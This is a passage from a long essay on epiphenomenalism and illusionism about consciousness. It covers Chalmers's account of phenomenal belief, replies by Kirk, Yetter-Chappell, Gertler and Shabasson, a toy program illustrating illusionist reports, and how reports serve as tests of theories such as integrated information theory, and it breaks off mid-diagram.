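The other problem is how we could refer to experiences if they have no effects. Shoemaker had pointed out that on a causal theory of reference nobody could name a feature that has no effects. Chalmers replies that the phrase "the largest star in the universe" refers to a particular star, whether or not that star has ever affected anyone who uses the phrase. To refer to something, he argues, we need only a concept that the thing could satisfy. Causes matter to many of our concepts because we mostly talk about what we know, and we know most things through their effects. We know our experiences by acquaintance instead, so we can use acquaintance to refer to them.

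### An experience inside a thought

The loyal mother has good evidence, but it is less clear that she *knows* her son is innocent. If she believes it purely out of loyalty and the film has no influence on her, her belief and her evidence merely happen to agree. Knowledge seems to require that the belief rest on the evidence. Normally this means that the evidence produces or sustains the belief, and an experience that has no effects can do neither.

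At the end of his 1996 chapter, Chalmers tentatively suggested that an experience might be part of a belief about it. He made this idea central in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), where he called his earlier discussion "at best suboptimal". He developed the idea through the example of Mary, the scientist who leaves her black and white room and sees something red.

Even in her room, Mary could think of the experience of seeing red as the kind that red things usually cause in people. Once she sees a tomato, she can also attend to her experience and think of it as "this one, whatever it is". Chalmers argues that neither thought contains what she learns. She learns that red things cause experiences with *such-and-such* a quality, and here she thinks of the quality by what it is like, not by its cause or by her attending to it.

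To show that this is a separate thought, he imagines Jill telling Jack that she is about to show him her favourite shape. She holds up a circle. Jack can think "Jill's favourite shape is this one", and he can also think "this one is a circle". The second thought adds information, because the first would also have been true if Jill had held up a square. Mary's thought that *this* quality is *such-and-such* is informative in the same way.

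Chalmers then asks what makes Mary's new concept a concept of that particular quality. He thinks the most natural answer is the red experience itself. When Mary attends to the experience, it becomes part of her concept, as if the concept had a slot that the quality fills. Such a concept lasts only as long as the experience. Back in her room, Mary keeps a concept of red that lasts longer but is less exact. Most of us likewise have trouble holding an exact shade in mind once it is out of sight.

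### "I am having this experience"

Suppose Mary looks at the tomato and thinks "I am having this experience", using "this" to refer to the quality itself and not just to whatever she is attending to. Suppose also that two physical duplicates of her, one who sees colours inverted and one who is a zombie, look at identical tomatoes, and their brains produce the same sentence as hers.

Mary's experience is red, and the red quality is part of her thought, so she is thinking that she has an experience of that quality. Her thought cannot be false, because the quality that gives it its content is the one she is attending to. But it rules out her having the experience she will later get from grass, so it is not trivial like "I am here", which is true wherever the speaker is.

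The tomato gives Mary's inverted twin the experience that grass gives Mary. The twin's thought therefore contains a green quality, and she correctly thinks that she is having an experience of *that* quality. She and Mary both have true beliefs, but different ones. Their beliefs differ more than those in the usual examples of physical duplicates who mean different things. In Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the lakes is a compound other than H2O. People there refer to a different substance when they say "water", but they think of it as people on Earth do, as the clear liquid around them. Mary and her inverted twin also think of their experiences in different ways.

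The zombie twin has no experience to fill the slot, so Chalmers thinks its concept is most plausibly empty. When the zombie says "I am having this experience", the thought behind the words makes no definite claim. One might call the thought false, though Chalmers finds it perhaps more plausible to say that it is neither true nor false, and in either case it differs from Mary's belief.

This gives Chalmers another answer to the zombie argument. He and his zombie twin share a *judgment*, in his functional sense of the word, but his belief contains an experience, so the twin cannot have it. He therefore no longer needs to say that they share a belief that only he is justified in holding. The two beliefs also come about in different ways, because the experience is part of one of them.

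It also partly repairs the weakness in the case of the loyal mother. Chalmers compares a belief about experience with one inferred from another belief. In a good inference, the conclusion fits the premises, the premises lead the person to the conclusion, and the person is justified in believing the premises. In Mary's case, the content of her belief matches the quality, the quality is part of the belief, and she is acquainted with it. Because her belief contains her evidence, the two cannot agree merely by chance.

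Some philosophers object that only a belief can justify another belief, because whatever justifies a belief must itself be justified. Chalmers sees no reason to accept this. We ordinarily think that the way a leaf looks helps to justify the belief that something green is there, although the look is not a belief and cannot itself be justified or unjustified.

### How far the certainty reaches

Only a small class of beliefs is protected from error in this way. Beliefs such as "I am in pain" and "my tooth hurts" normally use lasting concepts that the person already had, and Chalmers accepts that they can be false. For example, a person who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. An attempt to form a momentary concept can also fail. Chalmers imagines Nancy, who tries to attend to the exact shade of a patch without noticing that its left and right halves are slightly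 different reds. There is no single shade for her to attend to, so she fails to form a concept of the right kind, though she may believe she has.

To justify ordinary beliefs about pain, Chalmers adds an inference. The patient attends to the ache and thinks "this is *such-and-such*", recognises that *such-and-such* is what they have in mind when they think of pain, and concludes that they are in pain. Only the first of these thoughts is immune to error, so it is the one Chalmers can best defend. But the patient cannot put it into words for the dentist, because Chalmers grants that no public word is sure to have the same content for different people.

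Tim Bayne raised a different worry. People can misjudge an experience when they are not paying attention, so certainty must depend on attention as well as acquaintance. But we cannot be certain that we are paying proper attention, so acquaintance seems to leave as much room for doubt as a reliable link. Chalmers answers that this shows at most that we might be less certain than we suppose. He thinks the reliable link is undermined by cases in which the person's evidence is the same but the belief is false, and Bayne's argument does not provide such a case.

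He still has to explain why an experience that is part of a thought should be available to the thinker. Some physicalists also find acquaintance appealing, and Gertler (2019), in *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism*, discusses Joseph Levine's objection to their version. Even if an experience is a brain state and the thought about it physically contains that state, the thinker need not be aware of the state. A thought may involve millions of neurons without making the thinker aware of any of them. Chalmers replies for dualists that we can hardly conceive of an experience that nobody is acquainted with, so awareness of the experience may come with having it. But if experiences are inert, one can still ask what connects them to anyone.

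### Pictures on the soles of the feet

Robert Kirk's *Zapping the Zombies* starts from things people do with their experiences. Someone tastes two wines, attends to each, compares them and buys another bottle of the one they prefer. To attend and compare, a person has to store, retrieve and classify information, and these are causal processes. If experiences cause nothing, they can't carry out these processes. Kirk's epiphenomenalist holds that people consist only of bodies and inert experiences, so the body has to carry them out.

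Kirk tests whether the body's activity could be about the experiences by imagining his zombie twin, Zob. The laws of Zob's world change, and the visual processes in his brain begin to produce moving coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match those processes in every significant detail, and a visitor who looked at them would see an accurate record of Kirk's visual experience. Zob never looks at his soles, and nobody would say that his thoughts are about the pictures or that anyone is acquainted with them.

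Suppose the new laws had instead given Zob inert experiences. Like the pictures, these would come from the brain, match its processes and have no effect on them. The experiences would be nonphysical, but Kirk sees no reason why that should help. They would be even harder to reach than the pictures, which Zob could see if he took off his shoes. Kirk concludes that epiphenomenalism is incoherent as well as false. He thinks anyone who can conceive of zombies must be able to conceive of epiphenomenalism, so he concludes that zombies are inconceivable too. He argues for the same conclusions in *The inconceivability of zombies* (2008). As Yetter-Chappell describes it, his example there replaces the pictures with minute electrical currents in the brain.

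### Dualists all the way down

Yetter-Chappell agrees with Chalmers that the zombie lacks our beliefs, but she thinks Kirk has shown that Chalmers's answer is incomplete. It needs an explanation of why her own experience of an itch can be part of her thoughts but another person's experience or a teacup cannot.

She begins by explaining why epiphenomenalism looks paradoxical. She thinks people reason roughly as follows. I am a physical creature, and my beliefs are physical states. Experiences are nonphysical and don't affect anything physical. So they have no bearing on me or my beliefs, and I could never know about them. She points out that this reasoning combines a physicalist's view of the person with a dualist's view of experience, and that a dualist should never have accepted the combination. The title of her paper, *Dualism all the way down*, sums up her advice that anyone who thinks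 experiences are nonphysical should also think that the people who have them are at least partly nonphysical.

On this view, the brain generates a conscious subject, and experiences are part of that subject. Her noticings, beliefs and desires are conscious states too. When she notices that her leg itches, the itch is part of the noticing and the noticing is part of her, so no causal link is needed to connect them. Her zombie twin has no beliefs, only the brain activity that would produce them in a world with the right laws.

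This gives Yetter-Chappell a reply to Kirk. He looks for a special link between experiences and the *brain*, and finds none that the pictures or currents could not share. She thinks the link that matters is between experiences and the subject. An experience is by its nature something that someone undergoes, while a picture or a current need not be part of anyone's mind. If Zob's world acquired laws that produce experiences, the laws would create a person there for the first time, rather than put an existing person in touch with something new. Kirk also cannot restore the parallel by lumping the currents together with a mind and calling the result a subject. Lumping a mind together with the Eiffel Tower would not make the result aware of the tower.

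Rudd asked what would join separate experiences into one mind if they cannot act on one another. Different brain processes handle a cardinal's colour, shape and song, but the person has a single experience of a singing red bird. Yetter-Chappell suggests that the psychophysical laws apply to the working brain as a whole and so produce a unified experience from the start. This is possible, though she admits that a full defence would need more detail.

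Her reply seems good enough against the charge of incoherence, because it consistently describes people as being in contact with inert experiences. It explains less well how people compare experiences. The drinker's conscious preference may contain the taste of the wine, but the brain determines which wine the preference is for. Yetter-Chappell accepts that, under different laws, the brain activity behind her thought that pleasure is good could have come with pain. She would then have thought, in effect, that pain is good, which she calls thinking in "word-salad".

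She insists that this shows only that we *could* have been wrong, not that we might be wrong now. When she judges that pain is bad, she has its badness in mind as evidence. But the unlucky thinker also has pain in mind, with all its badness, and still judges that it is good. So having an experience as evidence does not guarantee judging in line with it. An experience that forms part of a thought determines what the thought is about, but not what the thinker judges about it.

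### Cilantro and the flame

Yetter-Chappell's solution also makes much more of the mind inert. If wanting tea is a conscious state made of experience, it doesn't cause anyone to go to the kettle. She accepts that, on her view, the thought that the tea is ready doesn't cause someone to say "the tea is ready", just as an ache doesn't cause someone to say "that hurts".

Gertler tries to avoid this by limiting epiphenomenalism to felt qualities. She holds that beliefs, desires and intentions can cause behaviour, as long as they do not do so because of how they feel. She is not much troubled if the felt itch plays no part in making her scratch a mosquito bite, since her dog seems to scratch in a similarly unreflective way. Losing the power to act on considered reasons would be worse, but most theories explain that power by attitudes, not feelings.

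Gertler also thinks that acquaintance can connect the feelings to the attitudes. In one example, Alexis tries cilantro for the first time, finds that it tastes like soap, says "yuck!" and vows never to eat it again. According to Gertler, Alexis is acquainted with the taste, and the taste is part of her judgment that cilantro is unpleasant, not a cause of it. She then classes it more generally as unpleasant, which leaves her with a negative association that no longer includes the taste. This association causes her to avoid cilantro, perhaps long after she has forgotten why. The taste therefore helps to explain what she does without causing it.

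Gertler uses the idea, which she calls speculative, to answer James. An animal called Match feels pain near a flame, forms a negative association and keeps away. Another, Mismatch, feels pleasure there, forms a positive association and burns to death. Natural selection would then favour animals whose feelings fit their needs, even though the feelings cause nothing.

The difficulty is that Match and Mismatch do different things, so their brains must differ, and there seem to be only two explanations. If their feelings are responsible for the difference, then feelings affect the brain, and the physical is not causally closed, even if we call the connection acquaintance instead of causation. If their feelings are not responsible, then an animal could have Match's brain and Mismatch's feelings, and it would avoid the flame as quickly as Match does. This is the swapped animal of James's puzzle,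 which selection cannot remove. Alexis's brain raises the same question, since it would have produced "yuck!" and a lifelong avoidance of cilantro even if the taste had been delicious or absent.

Gertler has a better answer to Papineau's objection about simplicity, which is that an experience with causes but no effects would be unlike anything else science recognises. She replies that scientists generally detect things by their effects, so they would not have found other things of this kind even if there were many. Their failure to find any is therefore no evidence against inert experiences. For the same reason, only acquaintance could give us evidence for them.

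### What the dentist hears

John Foster objected in 1991 that even if each of us privately uses "pain" for an experience, this can't affect what the *spoken* word means, because the private interpretation doesn't influence how anyone speaks. Yetter-Chappell replies by considering what communication requires. When a patient tells a dentist "that hurts", the brain that produces the words also produces the conscious thought that it hurts. The sound then causes the dentist's brain to produce a matching thought. The patient can count on this, and Yetter-Chappell thinks anything else we say about what a sound means is a matter of convention.

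This may be enough to make the sentence meaningful, and acquaintance may be enough for the patient to know that it is true. But the ache still plays no part in causing the sentence. Yetter-Chappell asks why brains produce thoughts and talk about experience at all, but offers no explanation of her own. She says physicalists need one too, and the epiphenomenalist can accept whatever explanation they find.

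## 2016 to 2024: Explaining the reports without consciousness

Chalmers, Robinson and Yetter-Chappell all try to show how people can know about experiences that did nothing to produce their words. Another response is to deny that such experiences exist. If the brain produces the sentence "my tooth hurts" and there is no ache beyond the brain's activity, nobody has to explain how the sentence comes to match the ache. Philosophers who take this view must instead explain why people are so sure that they have experiences.

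### Two senses of "seem"

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held this view long before it had its present name. In 1979 he wrote that a person's stream of consciousness consists only of judgments. Behind the reports we make aloud, he said, are episodes of judging that things are so, and beyond these, as far as introspection goes, there is only "darkness". On this account, a person with toothache judges that they have a throbbing pain on the left side, but there is no separate throbbing for the judgment to describe.

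Chalmers answered in 1996 that when he looks inward he finds sensations, pains and emotions, which come with judgments but are not only judgments. He joked that Dennett might be a zombie, but suggested more seriously that Dennett had been observing his own mind as if from outside, where a theorist finds only sorting, labelling and reacting.

Dennett had meanwhile offered a more careful argument in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He argued that a theory of experience has to explain why things seem to us the way they do, and that his theory does this and so explains everything about experience that needs explaining. Chalmers replied that "seem" has two senses. A tomato can seem red to people in the sense that they experience it as red, or in the sense that they are disposed to judge that it is red. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* gives an example of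 the second sense: it seems incredible that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are stars in the observable universe. Someone who says this is reporting a judgment and need not be feeling anything in particular. Chalmers thought that a theory of experience must explain how things seem in the first sense, and that Dennett's theory explains only why we judge and talk as we do.

This identifies the point of disagreement, which later arguments on both sides keep returning to. It does not refute Dennett, who denied that the first sense describes anything further.

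### Frankish's illusionism

In 2016 the philosopher Keith Frankish proposed the name *illusionism* for the view that experience in the full sense does not exist and only seems to. His article opened a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, followed by nearly twenty responses. One of them, *Delusions of consciousness* (Blackmore, 2016), describes Frankish's aim as replacing the "hard problem" with the "illusion problem". The hard problem, as Chalmers named it, is why brain processes come with any experience at all. The illusion problem is why experience seems to exist, and why the illusion is so powerful.

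Many philosophers think illusionism contradicts itself. As William Seager put the objection, if consciousness is an illusion, it merely seems to exist, but if anything seems to exist, that seeming is a conscious state, so consciousness exists. Illusionists deny that seeming has to be conscious. On their view, consciousness seems to exist in the sense that people are disposed to judge that they have experiences, and a brain could have that disposition without having any experiences.

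Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, accepts this defence, although he is not an illusionist. He points out that people often wrongly think they see their whole field of view in detail. This mistake is a false judgment about their experience and need not be a further experience. Illusionists say the same about all experiences, which Chalmers finds implausible but not incoherent.

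Chalmers also distinguishes strong from weak illusionism. Weak illusionists accept that experience exists but think it lacks some feature it seems to have, such as being nonphysical. He argues that the weak view does little to remove the hard problem. If we were wrong to think that pain is nonphysical, we would still want to know why damage to a tooth feels like anything. Only strong illusionists, who deny that there is any such feeling, can say that the question rests on a mistake.

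Frankish puts his view more mildly. In a passage quoted in *Are Feels Real?*, he says that people certainly see, taste and feel pain, and that illusionists deny only a certain theory of what these experiences are. On this view, a patient who says "my tooth hurts" may well be telling the truth about a state of the nervous system that helped to cause the words. The report is then true for the same sort of reason as a report about a table. Chalmers thinks strong illusionists should be blunter and deny that anyone feels pain, because the pain that seems obvious to us is pain in the sense they reject.

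### The meta-problem

Illusionists need to explain why people talk about consciousness as they do. Chalmers calls the general version of this task the *meta-problem of consciousness*, the problem of explaining why we think consciousness is hard to explain. It covers remarks such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" and the belief that other people might see green things the way we see red ones. Chalmers wants an explanation that does not mention consciousness. He expects one to exist because talking is behaviour, and he thinks everyone needs it, whether or not they believe experience is real.

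In one of his earlier attempts to explain reports of experience without consciousness, in his 1996 book, Chalmers described a machine that says it "just sees" a red tricycle because it has direct access to what it perceives but not to the details of how it is built. Real programs can be limited in the same way. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from 1972, could perceive a simulated world, reason about it and give some justification for what it knew, but it had no knowledge of its own code.

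By 2018 Chalmers thought that direct access alone could not explain why people find pain mysterious. People also know directly, without looking for evidence, that they believe Canberra is in Australia. They do not know how their brains store the belief, yet they do not find beliefs mysterious in the way they find pains mysterious. So the explanation needs something that applies to pain but not to belief.

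Colour vision may help explain why people report simple qualities in their experience, even if experience has none. Vision presents redness as a simple quality on the surface of a tomato, but many philosophers think tomatoes have no such quality. The visual system has to track which objects are alike without information about the physics of their surfaces. The easiest solution is to represent similar objects as sharing a simple quality, whether or not they really do. Derk Pereboom and others suggest that introspection does something similar. It has to track which mental states are alike without access to neurons, so it represents the states as having simple qualities of their own.

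Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, has a related theory that what we call awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. He argues that some element of illusionism is almost certainly necessary in any working theory of consciousness, because the brain's internal models are never fully accurate. That seems right, but an inaccurate model can still be a model of something real, just as a street map that leaves out the hills can still be a map of a real town. An opponent could say that introspection gives a simplified picture of real experiences, so inaccuracy alone supports only weak illusionism.

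Chalmers combines these ideas. Suppose a robot sees a red square. The physical relation between them is complicated, involving light, sensors and a lot of computing. The robot doesn't need these details, so its model of itself contains only a simple relation, "being aware of", and a simple quality, "red". If asked what is going on, it would say that it is directly aware of redness. Chalmers admits that this is closer to a detailed statement of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

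It also leaves an important difference unexplained. People accept fairly easily that tomatoes are not really coloured in the way they look, but hardly anyone accepts that their own pains are not really felt. If the brain made up both kinds of quality for the same reason, it is unclear why we should believe in one so much more firmly than the other. The philosopher François Kammerer has studied this difficulty, and Chalmers says that any theory of this type needs further ideas to deal with it.

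No one knows how common the puzzling intuitions are, either. Chalmers cites an experiment by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, who found that people judge phenomena tied to subjective experience relatively hard for science to explain. He knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people can conceive of zombies or on what they would say about Mary.

### A program that cannot name its colours

Luke Muehlhauser and the programmer Buck Shlegeris tried to write a program that would make such reports. They worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was investigating which beings matter morally. Muehlhauser (2017), in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*, explains that critics often say theories of this kind lack detail, and that the program was a first attempt to answer them.

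A user can tell the program that it has "experienced" a colour, or ask it a question. Each colour is a number from 0 to 255, and the numbers form a circle, so 255 is next to 0. The program stores these numbers in its memory, but the part that answers questions receives only the differences between them, along with axioms that represent what the program knows. A standard theorem prover called Z3 then works out whether a statement must be true, must be false, or could be either.

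This arrangement limits what the program can report. It can determine whether two colours it has seen were the same, and which of two colours is closer to a third. When asked whether the fourth colour was number 20, it returns "I don't know", although the colour's number is in its memory. Muehlhauser compares this with a person who can say that red is closer to orange than to blue but cannot say what red is like.

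In notes published with the code under the same title, Shlegeris gives sample output. When asked whether two agents, Bob and Jane, have the same qualia for every colour, the program answers that both the statement and its negation are possible. It also answers that an agent could have an illusion of red. But when asked whether Buck could have an illusion that he is having the experience of redness, it answers, "No, that's impossible."

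That last answer comes from Kammerer's idea about how people think of illusions. We suppose that an illusion of a thing affects our minds as really perceiving it would, but the thing is absent. To have an illusion of an experience of red, then, you would have to be affected just as you are when you really have that experience. But being affected in that way *is* having the experience, so it would be both present and absent. Anyone who thinks of illusions like this will conclude that nobody can be wrong about having an experience, whether or not experiences exist. Chalmers thinks this explains part of our resistance to illusionism. It cannot explain all of it, because people resist just as strongly when told that we have no experiences, even if the word "illusion" is never used.

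The program shows that some familiar claims about experience can come from a system with limited access to its own states and a few assumptions about minds. But its answer "I don't know" is much weaker than the claim that red has a quality words cannot convey. The answer about Bob and Jane means only that the axioms do not settle the matter, and the program would give the same answer about their heights if its axioms did not mention height. Shlegeris had wanted something closer to the human thought that no exchange of questions between two people could ever reveal whether their colours matched, but the logic he was using could not express it. The claim that experience cannot be illusory follows from a theory of illusion that the programmers put into the axioms. None of these outputs is the claim that physics cannot explain experience, which is the main concern of the meta-problem.

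Muehlhauser does not think the program is a compelling answer to the critics, or that it is close to having interests that matter morally. He had hoped for a series of increasingly elaborate programs, continuing until researchers found it hard to name any feature of human consciousness that the latest one did not show in simplified form. He gave up the plan because the programming took more work and taught him less about the theories than he had expected. The website Reducing Suffering links to another small program, based on the idea that introspection does not reveal how the brain produces the idea of experience. The website adds that this does not explain what thoughts are.

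Elitzur's test took a machine's unprogrammed puzzlement about qualia as a sign that it has them. Chalmers points out that most people would deny that a program as simple as the project's is conscious, yet some of its reports resemble ours. If larger systems continue this pattern, he says, we should be cautious about such tests.

### The debunking argument

Suppose that someone completes the explanation, so that we know exactly why people say and think that they are conscious, and consciousness appears nowhere in the account. Chalmers sets out the argument that an illusionist could then give:

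1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers call this a *debunking* argument, because it challenges a belief by explaining where the belief came from. Atheists sometimes argue this way about gods. If fear of a hostile universe and the way ideas spread between people are enough to explain why so many people believe in gods, the popularity of the belief is no evidence that gods exist, and the belief could be true only by luck. Someone who accepts the conclusion about consciousness has little reason left to believe in experience, but the conclusion is not quite illusionism, since an unjustified belief can be true.

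Chalmers has three replies. One is that the brain sciences can explain only our tendency to say and judge certain things, while what needs justifying is a belief. He thinks an experience is part of a belief about it, so no explanation of the complete belief could leave experience out. Another is that inferring a lack of justification from the explanation assumes that beliefs need the right causes, whereas he thinks acquaintance justifies beliefs about experience.

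His remaining reply is about what "independent" means. A neuroscientist could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing events in your brain, without mentioning the table. Those events could also happen without a table, if someone stimulated your brain in the right way. The explanation is independent of the table in both senses, but this does not undermine your belief, because the table did in fact cause those events. A debunker needs to show that the thing believed in plays no causal part in producing the belief, and is not part of what the explanation describes. A solution to the meta-problem would not show this about consciousness. Neurons cause behaviour even though a programmer's description of the brain's computations might never mention them, and experience might likewise play a part without being mentioned.

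The comparison with tables is a good reply for philosophers who think that experience causes our reports. Epiphenomenalists cannot use it because they say that experience plays no part in causing those reports, which is what the debunker needs to show. They have to rely on the other two replies, which concern beliefs and knowledge but not the words people say. Chalmers accepts that some discomfort remains, and he develops it into a separate argument that the match between our intuitions and our experience would be a coincidence.

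### Six ways to place consciousness

Chalmers lists six views about how consciousness relates to the processes that explain our intuitions about it:

- *Nihilism about the meta-problem.* There is no explanation of our intuitions that leaves consciousness out.
- *Correlationism.* Consciousness accompanies the processes but plays no causal part in them.
- *Realizationism.* Consciousness carries out the processes, somewhat as neurons carry out a computation.
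- *Strong illusionism.* The processes represent us as having special properties that nothing has, so there is no consciousness.
- *Consciousness as the thing modelled.* It is the ordinary brain state, such as perception or attention, that introspection represents inaccurately.
- *Consciousness as the modelling.* It is the state of representing oneself as having special properties.

Epiphenomenalism is a form of correlationism that holds that the brain causes experience, which Leibniz denied. Correlationists have to decide which mental processes experience accompanies. If it occurred only when a person was forming intuitions about it, a toothache would stop hurting whenever the patient wasn't thinking about it. Chalmers prefers the version on which experience accompanies the underlying perception, whether or not the person is reflecting on it. Every version makes it seem like luck that our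 intuitions about experience are right.

Chalmers regards the last two views as forms of weak illusionism, and the last seems to him to confuse a model with the thing it models. He thinks realists should try to develop realizationism, and physicalists who want to dissolve the hard problem should be strong illusionists. He recommends correlationism to neither group, although it is the view closest to the one he defended in 1996.

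### Does the argument reach experience itself?

*The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* concludes that the illusionist argument applies only to our beliefs about experience. Explaining how someone came to believe something does not show that the belief is false. A thirsty traveller in a desert might believe, out of wishful thinking, that there is water ahead, and by chance be right. The belief is true but unjustified, because the water had nothing to do with it. The paper relies on acquaintance to justify beliefs about experience, which would otherwise be unjustified too.

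The point about the traveller is correct, but it helps a believer in experience less than it may seem. Travellers who learn that thirst produced their belief in water ahead should stop relying on that belief, even though there may be water. Chalmers himself thought that without conclusive evidence of experience we should take ourselves to be zombies. So if the appeal to acquaintance fails, the argument about justification becomes a good reason to stop believing in experience as well.

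The paper also tries to show that experience is more than judgment. In one example, you watch a white box while the light on it slowly turns from white to red. You keep judging that the box is white, but its appearance changes. An illusionist can reply that you also notice the change in how the box looks, and that this noticing is a brain state. The other example is a newborn baby, who seems to have experiences without making any judgments about them. This will not persuade an illusionist, who does not accept that the baby has experiences in the disputed sense.

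### Shabasson's inversion chamber

Daniel Shabasson argues against belief in experience without relying on any explanation of our reports. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (2024), he argues that the idea of experience is incoherent. He distinguishes a state that is like something for a person, such as a pain, from the person's awareness of what it is like. He then considers whether the awareness can be mistaken and whether either could exist without the other, and he rejects every possible answer.

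The first possibility is that awareness can be mistaken. Shabasson imagines a chamber that alters your brain for ten minutes. One setting puts you in terrible pain that your awareness presents as intense pleasure, and you come out saying that you had a wonderful time. The other gives you intense pleasure that seems agonising. He bets that you would choose the setting on which the pain seems pleasant. If so, the pain itself does not matter to you, and the account does not need it. But awareness alone is not enough, because it would then be awareness of nothing.

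Shabasson also argues that a pain nobody is aware of is not a pain, adapting an example of Frankish's about two anaesthetics for a knee operation. The old one prevents pain. The new one lets the pain occur but prevents you from being aware of it in any way. Shabasson draws the conclusion from the fact that you would have no reason to prefer either.

This leaves the view, held by many dualists, that there is both pain and an awareness of it that cannot be wrong. Shabasson objects that this view makes experience impossible to define. Every experience would by its nature be something its subject knows to be an experience, so a definition of "experience" would have to contain the word. It would be like defining a cow as anything that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. You would have to find out whether an animal was a cow before you could apply the definition.

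The chamber is the most interesting part for an epiphenomenalist because it resembles what would happen under different psychophysical laws, where the patient's brain would produce the same contented report while the patient was in agony. A reviewer suggested to Shabasson that the pain in the chamber could be real but have no effects. He answered that even a pain without effects was supposed to be what it is like for the person, and in the chamber the awareness has that role instead.

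But the example depends on which sense of "seem" is meant. If it means that you *feel* pleasure, it is unclear what remains of the pain, and people who believe awareness is infallible will say the story makes no sense. If it means only that you *judge* the pain to be pleasant, you are suffering terribly while thinking and saying that all is well. Many people would refuse that setting, even knowing they would thank the operator afterwards.

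The charge of circularity is also open to doubt. Every triangle has three angles, but one can define a triangle as a closed figure with three straight sides, without mentioning angles. Similarly, knowledge of an experience might always accompany the experience without being part of the definition of experience. Shabasson has a better case when he asks what connects a pain to the awareness of it. Levine, who is not an illusionist, also finds this question baffling.

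Shabasson would replace experiences with sensory states of the brain. Scientists can describe these states without saying whether anyone is aware of them, so they do not raise his puzzles. He says only that illusionism is probably true, because he cannot rule out a coherent account of experience that humans are not clever enough to understand.

### What there is to explain

The main objection to all these views is that they explain our judgments about experience but not experience itself. Chalmers raised it in 1996 in reply to the comparison with belief in gods, which he called the most powerful argument against his position. People brought in gods largely to explain other things, such as the order in nature, so a better explanation of those things removes the reason to believe in gods. But experience is itself one of the things we want explained, and nobody brought it in to explain something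 else. Chalmers wrote that an explanation of our judgments satisfies us for about half a minute, and then we smell a rose and wonder why it is like *this*.

In 2018 Chalmers gave a short argument against strong illusionism. People sometimes feel pain, but if strong illusionism is true, nobody does, so strong illusionism is false. He thinks the claim that people feel pain is more obvious than any premise leading to illusionism.

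In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) had already answered critics who said that experience itself is what needs explaining. He objected that this begs the question. Everyone agrees that there is something we call "conscious experience" and that it needs explaining. The two sides disagree about whether it is experience in the full sense or an illusion of it. Frankish admits that we have a powerful intuition that the experience is real. But he thinks that while we know so little about the brain, the rational policy is to distrust the intuition and see how far illusionist research can get.

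Frankish's reply is fair as a research policy, since scientists can study why people make these claims without settling whether the claims are true. It is less satisfying to someone with toothache, who does not seem to be relying on an intuition. Chalmers concedes that illusionists predict he will find their view unbelievable, so his disbelief is not evidence against it. He says his evidence is the pain. He finds the illusionist's side of the exchange more interesting but thinks the other side is right. He adds that illusionists have yet to explain how having a mind without experience could be like this.

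Epiphenomenalists can make the same objection, but it is awkward for them because they accept their opponents' explanation of why they insist that the pain is real.

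## 2018 to 2026: Reports as a test of scientific theories of consciousness

Epiphenomenalists accept that the brain can produce every report of experience without the experience having any effect. Scientists who study consciousness should find this worrying, because reports are most of their evidence. In experiments on binocular rivalry, for example, a researcher shows a cat's face to one eye and a red house to the other. The person sees only one picture at a time, and the picture switches every few seconds. A theory of consciousness should explain why the cat becomes visible when it does. But the researcher cannot record what the person sees, and has to rely on the person to say "cat" or press a button.

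### Chalmers's challenge

In his 2018 paper on the meta-problem, Chalmers turned this dependence on reports into a test. If a theory identifies some mechanism as the basis of consciousness, its defenders should be able to explain how that mechanism plays a central part in producing our judgments about consciousness. He thinks it would be extremely strange if the mechanism responsible for consciousness had little to do with what we say about it. He had proposed a similar test in 1990, when he wrote that a complete theory must explain both why we are conscious and why we claim to be, and that the two explanations must fit together.

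The challenge concerns mechanisms, so epiphenomenalists can meet it. On Robinson's account, one brain event causes both the ache and the words "my tooth hurts". A theory fails the test if it ties the ache to one brain process and the words to an unrelated one.

Chalmers thinks integrated information theory has trouble here. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it by starting from features that he takes every experience to have, such as being unified, and asking what a physical system must be like to have them. The theory's measure, *phi*, depends on how a system's parts affect one another and is, roughly, high if cutting the system in two would destroy much of its influence on itself. According to the theory, a system is conscious if and only if its phi is above zero. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), a paper by supporters of the theory, adds that the pattern of causes and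 effects within the system accounts for what the experience is like, "with no additional ingredients". Some evidence supports the theory, since a practical stand-in for phi is low in coma, intermediate in minimally conscious patients and highest when people are awake.

According to integrated information theory, any system with high phi could be simulated by a computer that has zero phi and makes the same reports. The same computation would explain the reports in both cases, so phi seems to play no essential part in the explanation. Chalmers does not consider this objection decisive. A defender could say that phi helps to cause the reports in systems that have it, even though it is not necessary for them. Chalmers finds it far from obvious how phi would do this.

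Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, does better. It holds that many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain, and that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it to all of them. People can report only information that reaches the processes responsible for speech, so the workspace helps to explain why someone says "I see a cat". The theory does not yet explain why anyone finds seeing a cat mysterious.

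Other theories meet the challenge less well. Some tie consciousness to the biology of neurons, but a silicon duplicate would share our puzzlement. Others tie it to the collapse of the quantum wave function, which selects one of several possible courses of events. Chalmers suggests that a person who says "I am conscious" in the selected branch would probably say it in many of the others too, so the collapse would not explain the remark.

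### The loop and the chain

A year later, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) made a stronger claim in *The Unfolding Argument*, that integrated information theory is either false or beyond the reach of science. They relied on two mathematical results about neural networks. A *recurrent* network contains feedback loops, while signals in a *feedforward* network travel only one way. With enough units, networks of either kind can match any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. So for every recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that produces almost exactly the same outputs from the same inputs. Doerig and colleagues call replacing the recurrent network with the feedforward one *unfolding*.

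Two small devices, each with a button and a lamp, illustrate the idea. In each of three consecutive seconds, someone either presses the button once or leaves it alone. At the end, the lamp should light if the number of presses was odd.

```
Loop                    Chain

press → A ⇄ B           press 1    press 2    press 3
        ↓                  ↓          ↓          ↓
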